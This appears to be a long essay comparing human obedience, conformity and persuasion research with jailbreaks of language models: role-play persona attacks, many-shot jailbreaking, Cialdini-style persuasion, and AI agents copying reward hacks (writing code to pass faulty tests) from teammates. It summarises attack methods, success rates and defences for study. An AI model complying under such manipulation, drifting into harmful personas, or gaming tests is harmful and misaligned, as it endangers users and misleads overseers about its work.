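Like the bookkeeper who pays a forged invoice, most victims of deception do nothing they would consider wrong if the story were true. An employee who opens what looks like a new vacation policy is doing her job, and someone who invests with a trusted partner may be planning their future together. Prompt injections work similarly, because the model is mistaken about who is giving the instruction.

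The authorities disagreed about whether this excused the restaurant managers. Police in Massachusetts considered those who had obeyed the caller victims too and declined to charge them. An Arizona sheriff called such managers ignorant and thought they should be charged where the evidence supported it. Courts also reached different results. A jury in South Dakota acquitted a Hardee's assistant manager of kidnapping and rape, while a Burger King manager in Texas was fined $500 for unlawfully restraining a woman.

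False information explains Summers's first steps better than it explains what Nix did. Someone who believes a police officer is on the phone might reasonably ask an employee to empty her pockets. But no real officer could have authorised the assault, and Bradley refused a much milder demand after hearing the same caller. After leaving the restaurant, Nix told a friend that he had done something terribly bad, apparently before he learned that the call was a hoax. If so, he judged his actions wrong while still believing that a police officer had ordered them.

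## Role-play: leading a model out of its assistant persona

The restaurant caller got people to obey by lying about who he was. In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker instead asks the model to answer as a character who would not object to the request, and the model may then write things it would refuse to write as an assistant.

Role-play can work if, as Marks and colleagues suggest, post-training favours one of the many characters a model learned to portray in pre-training and leaves the others available. Some of those others are criminals or fanatics who would not refuse to discuss a crime. If the context leads the model to write as one of them, what it learned about refusing as the Assistant may apply only in part.

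Role-play can still produce harmful output. An actor can play a poisoner without hurting anyone, but if a model playing a chemist gives accurate instructions, a criminal can use them just as well as if the model had given them outside the fiction.

### Early persona attacks

Users and researchers devised many role-play attacks between 2022 and 2024. The best known, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), asked a chatbot to play an AI system without rules. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), inspired by Milgram's obedience experiments, had models imagine scenes nested inside one another. It reported leading results on models up to GPT-4o, but such rankings depend on how researchers count attempts. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) changed the number and arrangement of attempts, DeepInception and a simple rewriting attack swapped places in the ranking.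 Ready-made scripts now rarely work on the strongest commercial models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates were the weakest of four kinds of attack, succeeding in fewer than 3% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and fewer than 0.5% against Fable 5.

### How 275 roles became one direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant persona inside three models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can measure the distance and direction from one point to another.

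The team drew up 275 roles, including teacher, consultant, ghost and demon. They wrote five instructions for each role and asked the same 240 questions under every instruction, which produced 1,200 answers per role. The questions, such as how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, were meant to bring out differences in character. The team used another model to check which answers were in character, then averaged the activations over those answers to get each role's position in the space.

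Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points differs most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. When the models answered without a role, they were almost at the consultants' end, within 3% of the limit of the range. On the next nine directions, they were much nearer the middle. The biggest difference among a model's characters is therefore roughly how much they resemble the assistant. A subtraction turns this into a measure:

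Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across fully played roles

The further an answer's activations lie along this axis, the more assistant-like the model's state.

The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. Lu and colleagues also took models that had only been pre-trained, pushed their activations towards the assistant end, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models wrote more often about supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and less often about religious purposes. Post-training apparently built the assistant partly from the kinds of helpful people the model could already imitate.

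### Attacks, steering and a limit on drift

Lu and colleagues tested persona attacks with 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. The roles were characters likely to comply, such as an extremist who promotes violence. The three models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases when given both the role and the question, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question.

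These figures do not show that distance from the assistant is the reason. To test this, the team steered the model by adding a multiple of the axis to its activations, or subtracting one, while it wrote. Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, usually without an outright refusal. For example, a model playing an environmental extremist suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Steering away from the assistant made the attacks slightly more successful.

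Steering also changed how the models described themselves. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, it gave a human name and claimed over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

Constant steering would affect ordinary answers too, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which acts only when a model strays too far. At each chosen layer, it applies this rule:

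h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

*h* is the layer's activations, *v* is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the model is at position 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At position 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds two units of *v* and moves the model back to 5.

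Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models the team tested it on, without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the attacks succeeded at the rates above before capping, roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. The team chose the best of many settings using these same kinds of attack, so the reduction might be smaller on new kinds.

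Distance from the assistant persona only partly explains harmful answers, because the character the model takes up also matters. In another test, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role, asked an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But demons gave more harmful answers than angels, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

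### Drift without an attacker

Models can also leave the assistant persona when nobody is trying to make them. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with programming and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved furthest when the simulated users disclosed painful feelings, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or demanded to know what its experience was like.

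Some of these conversations became dangerous. One simulated user, who was developing a theory that the model was conscious, mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". In another conversation, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the team replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and Llama identified signs of distress. Real users might write differently from simulated ones, but a vulnerable person could plausibly set off the same drift without knowing it.

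*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a possible mechanism in a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The paper identified patterns of activity that normally accompany role-play and storytelling, and called this state Immersive Simulation Mode. One of its main patterns appeared in 4.3% of the answers that the model gave as the ordinary assistant, but in up to 23% when the user expressed stress. The assistant then sometimes adopted a theatrical tone and wrote stage directions.

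### Evidence from newer models

The Assistant Axis study examined three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B. Anyone can download and examine these models, but none was among the most capable of its time. Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed commercial models, so most newer evidence concerns behaviour. Anthropic has questioned whether models with longer post-training will remain as persona-like.

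Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, including some large recent ones. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective category, producing unsafe answers in 35.7% of cases, compared with 11.08% for plain requests. However, three of the large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, averaged over all kinds of attack. These models may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the disguised requests. The exact percentages are unreliable because, in a check against human ratings, the automated judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

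Drift still occurs in some of the newest commercial models. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) inserted an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best, into records of long programming sessions. In a fresh conversation, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of programming it might name a favourite. A judge scored how assistant-like each answer was from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared each model's score with its score after meaningless text of equal length. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower after programming, GPT-6 scored almost the same, and Fable 5.1 fell in between.

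These scores measure how a model talks. Saying it likes Python does not make a model dangerous, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether drift made models easier to jailbreak. The size of the effect also depended on which model acted as judge.

### Actors and prison guards

People take on roles too, and trained actors do it deliberately. Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of 15 actors while they silently answered questions such as whether they would tell their parents if they fell in love. The actors answered about a close friend, as themselves, as themselves in a British accent, and as Romeo or Juliet. When they were in character, activity fell in parts of the frontal lobe involved in thinking about oneself and rose in the precuneus, towards the back of the brain.

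Brown and colleagues suggested that acting may involve a "loss of self". Their accent condition makes this less convincing, because activity fell in a similar, though weaker, pattern when the actors kept their own identity and gave their own answers. The fall alone does not show that someone has set their own values aside. Greaves (2026), in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, describes a later experiment in which actors' brains responded less to their own names while they rehearsed in character. The field is still small, and researchers are repeating the Romeo and Juliet study.

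In the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo recruited 24 young men to play guards and prisoners in a university basement. PsyPost reports that only about a third of the guards abused prisoners, although all of them had the same role. That counts against the textbook explanation that the role itself overwhelmed the guards' values and made them cruel.

*Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) draws on the experiment's archives and on interviews with 15 participants. According to Crisis Now, Le Texier found that the experimenters had trained the guards, and that Zimbardo had told them at the start that he was studying what leads to violence and loss of identity. *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* (Perry, 2025) also describes experimenters coaching guards to dehumanise prisoners. One guard told the reporter Ben Blum that he had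 treated the experiment as "a kind of an improv exercise" and believed he was doing what the researchers wanted. Orne's simulators likewise acted on what they thought the experimenters expected.

The persona attacks in Lu and colleagues' main test are closer to this coaching than to a bare role. Their instructions described a character who already favoured violence or oppression, so the model did not have to invent the cruelty. But a coached guard could see a real prisoner suffering and hold back, as most of the guards apparently did.

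### Returning to the assistant

An actor who leaves the stage goes back to a life with its own memories, friends and obligations. In *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience*, people who play patients for medical students compare leaving a role to taking off a coat and hanging it up. But the return may be incomplete. *Could Acting Training Improve Social Cognition and Emotional Control?* cites research in which people who had imagined being someone else described their own traits and memories as more like that person's afterwards.

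Role-play leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model can also return to its assistant persona. Danilov and colleagues found that a model playing each of four harmless roles, including a janitor and a dog, kept much of the activity associated with the assistant, such as a tendency to reassure the user. This activity was mostly absent for characters in stories the model wrote. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes evidence that models tend to stop following role instructions as a conversation gets longer and return to their default behaviour. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that AI agents reverted to the assistant when their role was no longer in the privileged instructions, even though it was still in the conversation.

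Lu and colleagues observed one such return in Qwen. They told it to play a broker in illegal financial information, and it consistently gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After several explanations, Qwen's activations were back in the assistant's range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

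The kind of question Qwen received apparently brought it back. Lu and colleagues tested this more generally by predicting a model's position on the axis from the user's latest message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change in position. The model mostly took up whatever persona the latest message called for. If a persona had momentum, each message would instead push the model a certain distance from wherever it already was, so the message should predict the change in position.

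Earlier turns still matter, partly because they shape what the user writes next. A role from the first turn also affected answers in the second, and in Ding and colleagues' sessions the drift appeared early and persisted. Yet a reminder and an example, together about 78 tokens (words or word fragments), restored the assistant's manner in nearly every model. An actor asked to do real harm mid-scene can stop without being reminded who they are.

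Marks and colleagues leave open whether something plays the Assistant the way an actor plays Romeo. The network might have aims of its own and only be playing the part. Or it might be more like a simulator, which produces characters but has no aims of its own, in which case there would be no performer to step out of the role.

A network may be able to recognise what its current character is doing wrong even if there is no performer behind that character. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes models with a second, "honest" persona that reviews the main persona's answers. In 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main persona, using DAN and a newer technique, the reviewer never approved a harmful answer. An automated attacker that also targeted the reviewer succeeded after an average of four attempts.

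## Many examples: the long-context jailbreak

A many-shot attack uses examples to demonstrate the character a model should play, whereas a role-play attack describes it. The attacker fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers one forbidden question after another, and puts the real question last. Language models learn in pre-training to continue text, and in this text the assistant never refuses. Refusal training still makes a refusal likely, but each example makes compliance a little more likely, and enough examples can outweigh the training.

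Early chatbots' contexts were too short for this attack. During 2023, the longest contexts grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million, the length of many novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested how attackers could use the extra length. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently got it to insult users and produce violent and deceitful content. About 128 were enough to make all five models in one test answer personality questions as a psychopath might. On dangerous requests, the success rate was still rising when the attacks reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

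Examples that did not match the final question could still work if they were varied. Examples of discriminatory content alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but examples from a wide range of topics other than deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself.

### The power law

Counting successes reveals little about an attack that almost never works. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model gave to a particular harmful answer, and averaged its logarithm over many questions. With *n* examples in the context, the results followed a power law:

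−log(probability of the harmful answer) = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

The left side is large when the answer is very unlikely and would be zero if the answer were certain. *C* sets the starting height, *α* sets how fast the value falls as the attacker adds examples, and *K* is the floor. With the invented values *C* = 16, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the right side is 16 divided by the square root of *n*.

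| Examples | −log(probability) | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 2 | 14% |
| 256 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 61% |

The value in the middle column halves each time the number of examples quadruples, so the underlying change is smooth. But the probability stays near zero until there are many examples, then climbs quickly. A tester who stopped at 16 examples would conclude that the attack hardly works.

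Models also followed power laws when they learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. That would explain why larger models were often more vulnerable. Among Claude 2.0 models, larger ones learned faster from examples, meaning they had a higher *α*. In the illustration, raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number of examples needed for a 37% probability from 256 to about 102.

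### What further training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked these curves while models went through ordinary post-training. They also trained models on versions of the attack with up to ten examples, rewarding harmless replies. Both kinds of training raised *C*, so a harmful answer started out less likely, but neither changed *α* much. If *C* doubled to 32 in the illustration, an attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 37%. That might protect a model with a short context, but an attacker with a longer one could add the extra examples. Halving *α* instead would have raised the number to 65,536.

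The training had apparently taught the models which answers to prefer without changing how much they learned from the context. Developers have good reason not to weaken this learning, because users rely on it whenever they show a model how they want something done.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more hopeful result with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on about 4,000 dialogues, which included normal conversations and attacks that contained up to 65 examples and ended in a proper reply. The curve became flat on three of four sets of test questions, two of which they had not used in training. On the fourth set it still sloped, but they estimated that jailbreaks would begin only at about 256 examples, roughly four times what the model's context could hold. The model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, and it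 refused fewer harmless requests than before. The longer attacks in the training may explain why it worked better than the earlier attempt, but nobody has shown that it would work as well on a much larger model.

### Examples as evidence about a character

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain the curve with Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for updating a belief as evidence comes in. On their account, the model starts with a low probability that the character it is writing is, say, a narcissist. Each answer that a narcissist would give is evidence that raises this probability. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. In slightly simplified notation:

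log-odds = *b* + *γN*^*β*

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, *N* is the number of examples, and *γ* is the weight of the evidence. *β* is less than 1 because later examples add less than earlier ones. If *b* is −6, *γ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, then 16 examples give log-odds of −2, or a 12% chance that the model answers in character. At 36 examples the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50%, and at 64 examples it is 88%. The behaviour switches within a fairly narrow range of *N*, even though the evidence builds up gradually.

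Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by asking small open-weight models whether they would say statements that suited characters such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with answers the researchers had not used to fit it. The formula also predicted well how many examples would switch the model from one character to the other. Steering the model's activations towards a character, much as Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant, added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, so a steered model needed fewer examples.

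Under this account, refusal training could lower *b*, the starting point, without changing the weight of the evidence, which would explain the training results. The account also suggests why varied examples work better, since a character who has produced only discriminatory content may not help with everything. But yes-or-no questions about personality are very different from detailed answers to dangerous requests, and the team did not test the largest models.

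In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. With each increase, the models' internal activations moved further from those typical of harmful requests and closer to those typical of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like a brief retraining on harmful answers, although the weights do not change. Their mathematical argument is approximate and is compatible with the Bayesian account.

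### Newer models and simple defences

Many-shot attacks worked less well on the commercial models that followed Claude 2.0. In Chen and colleagues' tests, they succeeded on about 10% of requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gradual escalation over several turns worked much better on the two commercial models, with success rates of 46% and 57%. Lengthening the many-shot attack to 256 examples raised the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 somewhat, to 10.7% and 12.1%.

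Those models are now old. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI tested the safeguards as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether these models learn less from harmful examples or other safeguards stop the attack.

Some simple defences work surprisingly well. When Anil and colleagues put a written warning before and after an attack with 205 examples, its success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refusal after the final question, which cut the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing the same example at the start of the context cut the rate only to 58%.

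The importance of position is hard to explain under either theory. Bigelow and colleagues' formula and Chen and colleagues' approximation both simply add up the examples, so one refusal should count about the same wherever it appears. But the models seem to give extra weight to the text that comes last.

### Asch's line judgments

People also follow examples, even when they can see that the examples are wrong. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, put one student in a room with six to eight others and asked them all to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students tested with the group gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of the misleading rounds, though about a quarter of them never did.

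Asch then varied the number of people who disagreed with the student:

| People giving the wrong answer | Student's errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Three people had nearly the full effect, and adding twelve more made no difference. A single ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their previous level. Even an ally who gave a different and worse answer reduced them to 9%, so breaking the group's agreement mattered more than having someone confirm the right answer.

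The main result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 202 usable participants, each facing five confederates, and found an error rate of 33%. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered it to 25%. Group pressure also shifted answers to political questions by an average of 38 percentage points. An earlier analysis of 44 close replications found an average error rate of 25%. At these error rates, most answers were independent, which textbooks often play down, as *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out.

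*Making better decisions in groups* distinguishes two reasons for conforming: wanting to fit in, and believing that other people know better. Asch heard both in his interviews. Some students quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, while others thought they had a defect and wanted to hide it. Either reason could make the curve level off. A student who is alone against four people is hardly more alone against fifteen. Some students also suspected that the group was following the first speaker, in which case the later answers added no new information.

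The curve for Claude 2.0 was very different. Five examples had no effect, and the effect was still growing after hundreds. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 64 examples. The comparison with Asch is loose, since he counted people answering in the same round, whereas a many-shot attack shows one assistant answering many questions in a row. Asch's 12 misleading rounds are a closer human match. Students who started out independent generally stayed independent, so repetition did not gradually wear them down, although 12 rounds are few compared with 256 examples.

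### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents that work in teams can see what other agents have done, which makes them a better match for Asch's students. In a case described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to make an automatic checker accept worthless proofs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Before long, the group had fraudulent solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

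Such cases cannot show how much the example itself contributed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents that picked up exploits from a message board would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions banned tricks for passing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent was honest if it did so or submitted correct code that failed, and it cheated if it wrote code to produce the faulty test's expected answer.

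Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
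| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate probably came from a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, though they had seen no cheating.

A single example produced most of the effect here, whereas a single opponent barely moved Asch's students and five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0. Cheating also takes less pressure than answering a dangerous question, because the agents had to break a rule in their instructions but did not have to overcome refusal training. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, was immune and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often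 than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

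### Conformity or a continued pattern

Vaid proposes two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, as when people break a rule more readily after seeing others get away with it. Or it may just give the model a method to repeat, as it would repeat any other pattern in its context.

Permission clearly matters, because the same code had different effects under different labels. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But permission cannot explain all of the cheating, because in one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

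The agents also needed little social pressure. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, and all 84 did when it appeared to be a teammate's. Even with no cheat to copy, 14% of agents cheated when the record showed six honest teammates failing the test, while none did when the record was empty. Those that cheated may have inferred that honest code would not pass.

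Both explanations are therefore partly right. Some of Asch's students conformed because they thought the others knew better, and some because they were afraid to stand out. The agents were more like the first group. They used the record to work out what the system would accept. Many cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can omit the real cause of a model's behaviour, so the experiments with labels are better evidence.

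Dissent helped the agents resist, as it had helped Asch's students. When agents saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A warning did much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after one, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

The effect lasted mainly while the cheat stayed in the context. In the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the comparison group's 32%.

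## Persuasion: testing Cialdini's seven principles on models

Unlike a many-shot attack, which shows a model what to do, a persuasive request gives it a social reason to comply. For example, the request may seem to come from an expert or follow a compliment. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues introduced persuasion as a systematic way to attack language models. According to Giarrusso and colleagues, that work catalogues forty techniques, grouped into thirteen strategies that range from logical argument to threats.

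The most direct comparison with people uses Robert Cialdini's shorter list of seven principles. These hold that people defer to experts (authority), act consistently with what they have already done (commitment) and help those they like (liking). They also return favours (reciprocity), want what is running out (scarcity), follow the crowd (social proof) and favour members of their own group (unity). Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested all seven on language models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026). They describe models as "parahuman", meaning that they act as if they had human motives although they have no human body or experience.

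### Three models and six regulated substances

The team tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, small models whose developers have since released much stronger ones. The team set all three to reason in writing before they answered. In every conversation, the user asked for help making one of six regulated substances: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine or a chemical used to make other drugs.

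For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. They ran every combination of 3 models, 6 substances, 7 principles and 2 prompt types 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal, a partial answer that left out details such as quantities, or a full answer. The judge's scores correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that the raters checked 70 conversations and that the headline figures count compliance "in some capacity", which apparently includes partial answers.

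Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% on average across the seven principles, but their effects were very different. The descriptions below come from the team's published examples.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changed | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asked, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model had just answered an easier question of the same kind | 47% | 83% |
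| Liking | The user praised the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user had written out notes for the model by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | The system was about to restart | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Students were said to look for such methods often | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The model's "sister" asked, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment contributed about a third of the total effect. Without it, the average rise would have been 12 percentage points.

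### The pilot on GPT-4o mini

A year earlier, the team's pilot study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), had found a much larger effect. In 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72%. Half the requests asked the model to call the user a jerk, and half asked how to make lidocaine, a common anaesthetic that is legal (Fortune, 2025). These requests are weak tests of a model's standards, because insulting someone who asked for it seems to harm no one.

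The effect shrank when the researchers broadened the test. With three more insults and two more drugs, the average rise was 28 percentage points. They also tested the larger GPT-4o on 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of these, the model always complied with the control prompt, and in 10 it never complied with either prompt. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Because persuasion did not raise compliance in the other 22, the average rise across all 49 was at most about 6 points.

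Meincke and colleagues noted that the effects in the main pilot were roughly ten times as large as is typical in social science experiments. This does not mean models are ten times as persuadable as people. A person who explains how to make an illegal drug risks prison, unlike a model. The pilot also drew its thousands of answers from a single model, while each data point in a psychology experiment usually comes from a different person.

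### When models notice the persuasion

The newer models sometimes recognised what the user was doing. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up." Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance "plummets" when a model detects a tactic, as they say it does when people notice that someone is manipulating them.

The researchers therefore had to make some of the persuasion less obvious. For scarcity, they hid the time until a scheduled restart among dull technical details so that the model would not suspect an artificial deadline. This makes the results harder to apply to ordinary users. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user needs no technical expertise, which seems fair for a compliment or a claim about a relative, but few people trying to hurry someone would think to disguise a deadline as system data. The study shows that a skilled persuader can find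 wording that works, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed.

### What the percentages measure

The researchers tested many candidate substances and kept six in a middle range, where models neither always refused nor always complied. This was a sensible way to detect an effect, but it means that the 35.3% is not an estimate of how often these models help people make drugs.

The choice of substances also affects how large the increase looks. The odds of compliance rose from about 0.55 to 1.05, a factor of 1.9. If persuasion multiplied the odds by the same factor for a request that normally succeeds once in a thousand tries, the success rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.19%. But nobody has shown that the factor is constant. In the pilot, the commitment prompt raised compliance with the lidocaine request from 0.7% to 100%, so persuasion can work even when the starting rate is low.

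Compliance with the control prompts, which were not meant to persuade, ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than any principle produced. In the published example, the control for commitment is just the plain question, which got an answer 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all did worse. On average, asking these models directly for drug instructions worked better than praising their explanations in the way the researchers did.

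The pilot's controls varied even more. The plain question about lidocaine almost never worked, but a control prompt that praised human beings and asked for a favour worked 99.9% of the time. Praising the model instead made no difference, because the control's success rate was already close to 100%.

These comparisons weaken the case that models respond to the principles as people do. Perhaps almost any change of wording can move a request towards or away from the examples on which a model learned to refuse. But if the wording had only random effects, some of the persuasive prompts should have lowered compliance, and compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle. The 21 results are not independent, because the three models were given the same seven pairs of prompts. If we count them as seven coin tosses, the chance that all would rise is one in 128, which is fairly good evidence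 that the principles matter. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had not adjusted some prompts to avoid detection.

The huge number of conversations makes the estimates for these particular prompts very precise, but it does not solve this problem, because one pair of prompts is a small sample of the ways to flatter someone. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, since the effects depended heavily on the wording.

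### Getting a foot in the door

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies. In a famous study of commitment in humans, *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) tested whether a small request makes people more likely to grant a large one later. Salespeople call this technique getting a foot in the door. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* describes their two experiments, which took place in Palo Alto, California.

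In the first, a caller from a supposed consumer group telephoned women at home. Three days later, he asked each to let five or six men into her house for two hours to count and classify her household products.

| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Answered a few questions about household soaps, if willing | 52.8% |
| Only agreed to answer questions later, if willing | 33.3% |
| Heard about the group but received no request | 27.8% |
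| No first call | 22% |

About a third of the women refused the small request, and none of them later agreed to the large one. Freedman and Fraser still counted them in the first two rows, which makes the comparison fair because a woman who agrees to a survey may be more obliging in general. Without the refusers, the figure in the first row would have been close to 80%, but much of the increase could have come from selecting obliging people.

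In the second experiment, researchers asked residents to put up a huge, badly lettered road-safety sign that would hide most of the front of their house. Fewer than 20% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those asked two weeks earlier to display a small road-safety sign. The rate was 47% among residents first asked to sign a petition or to display a small sign about keeping California beautiful.

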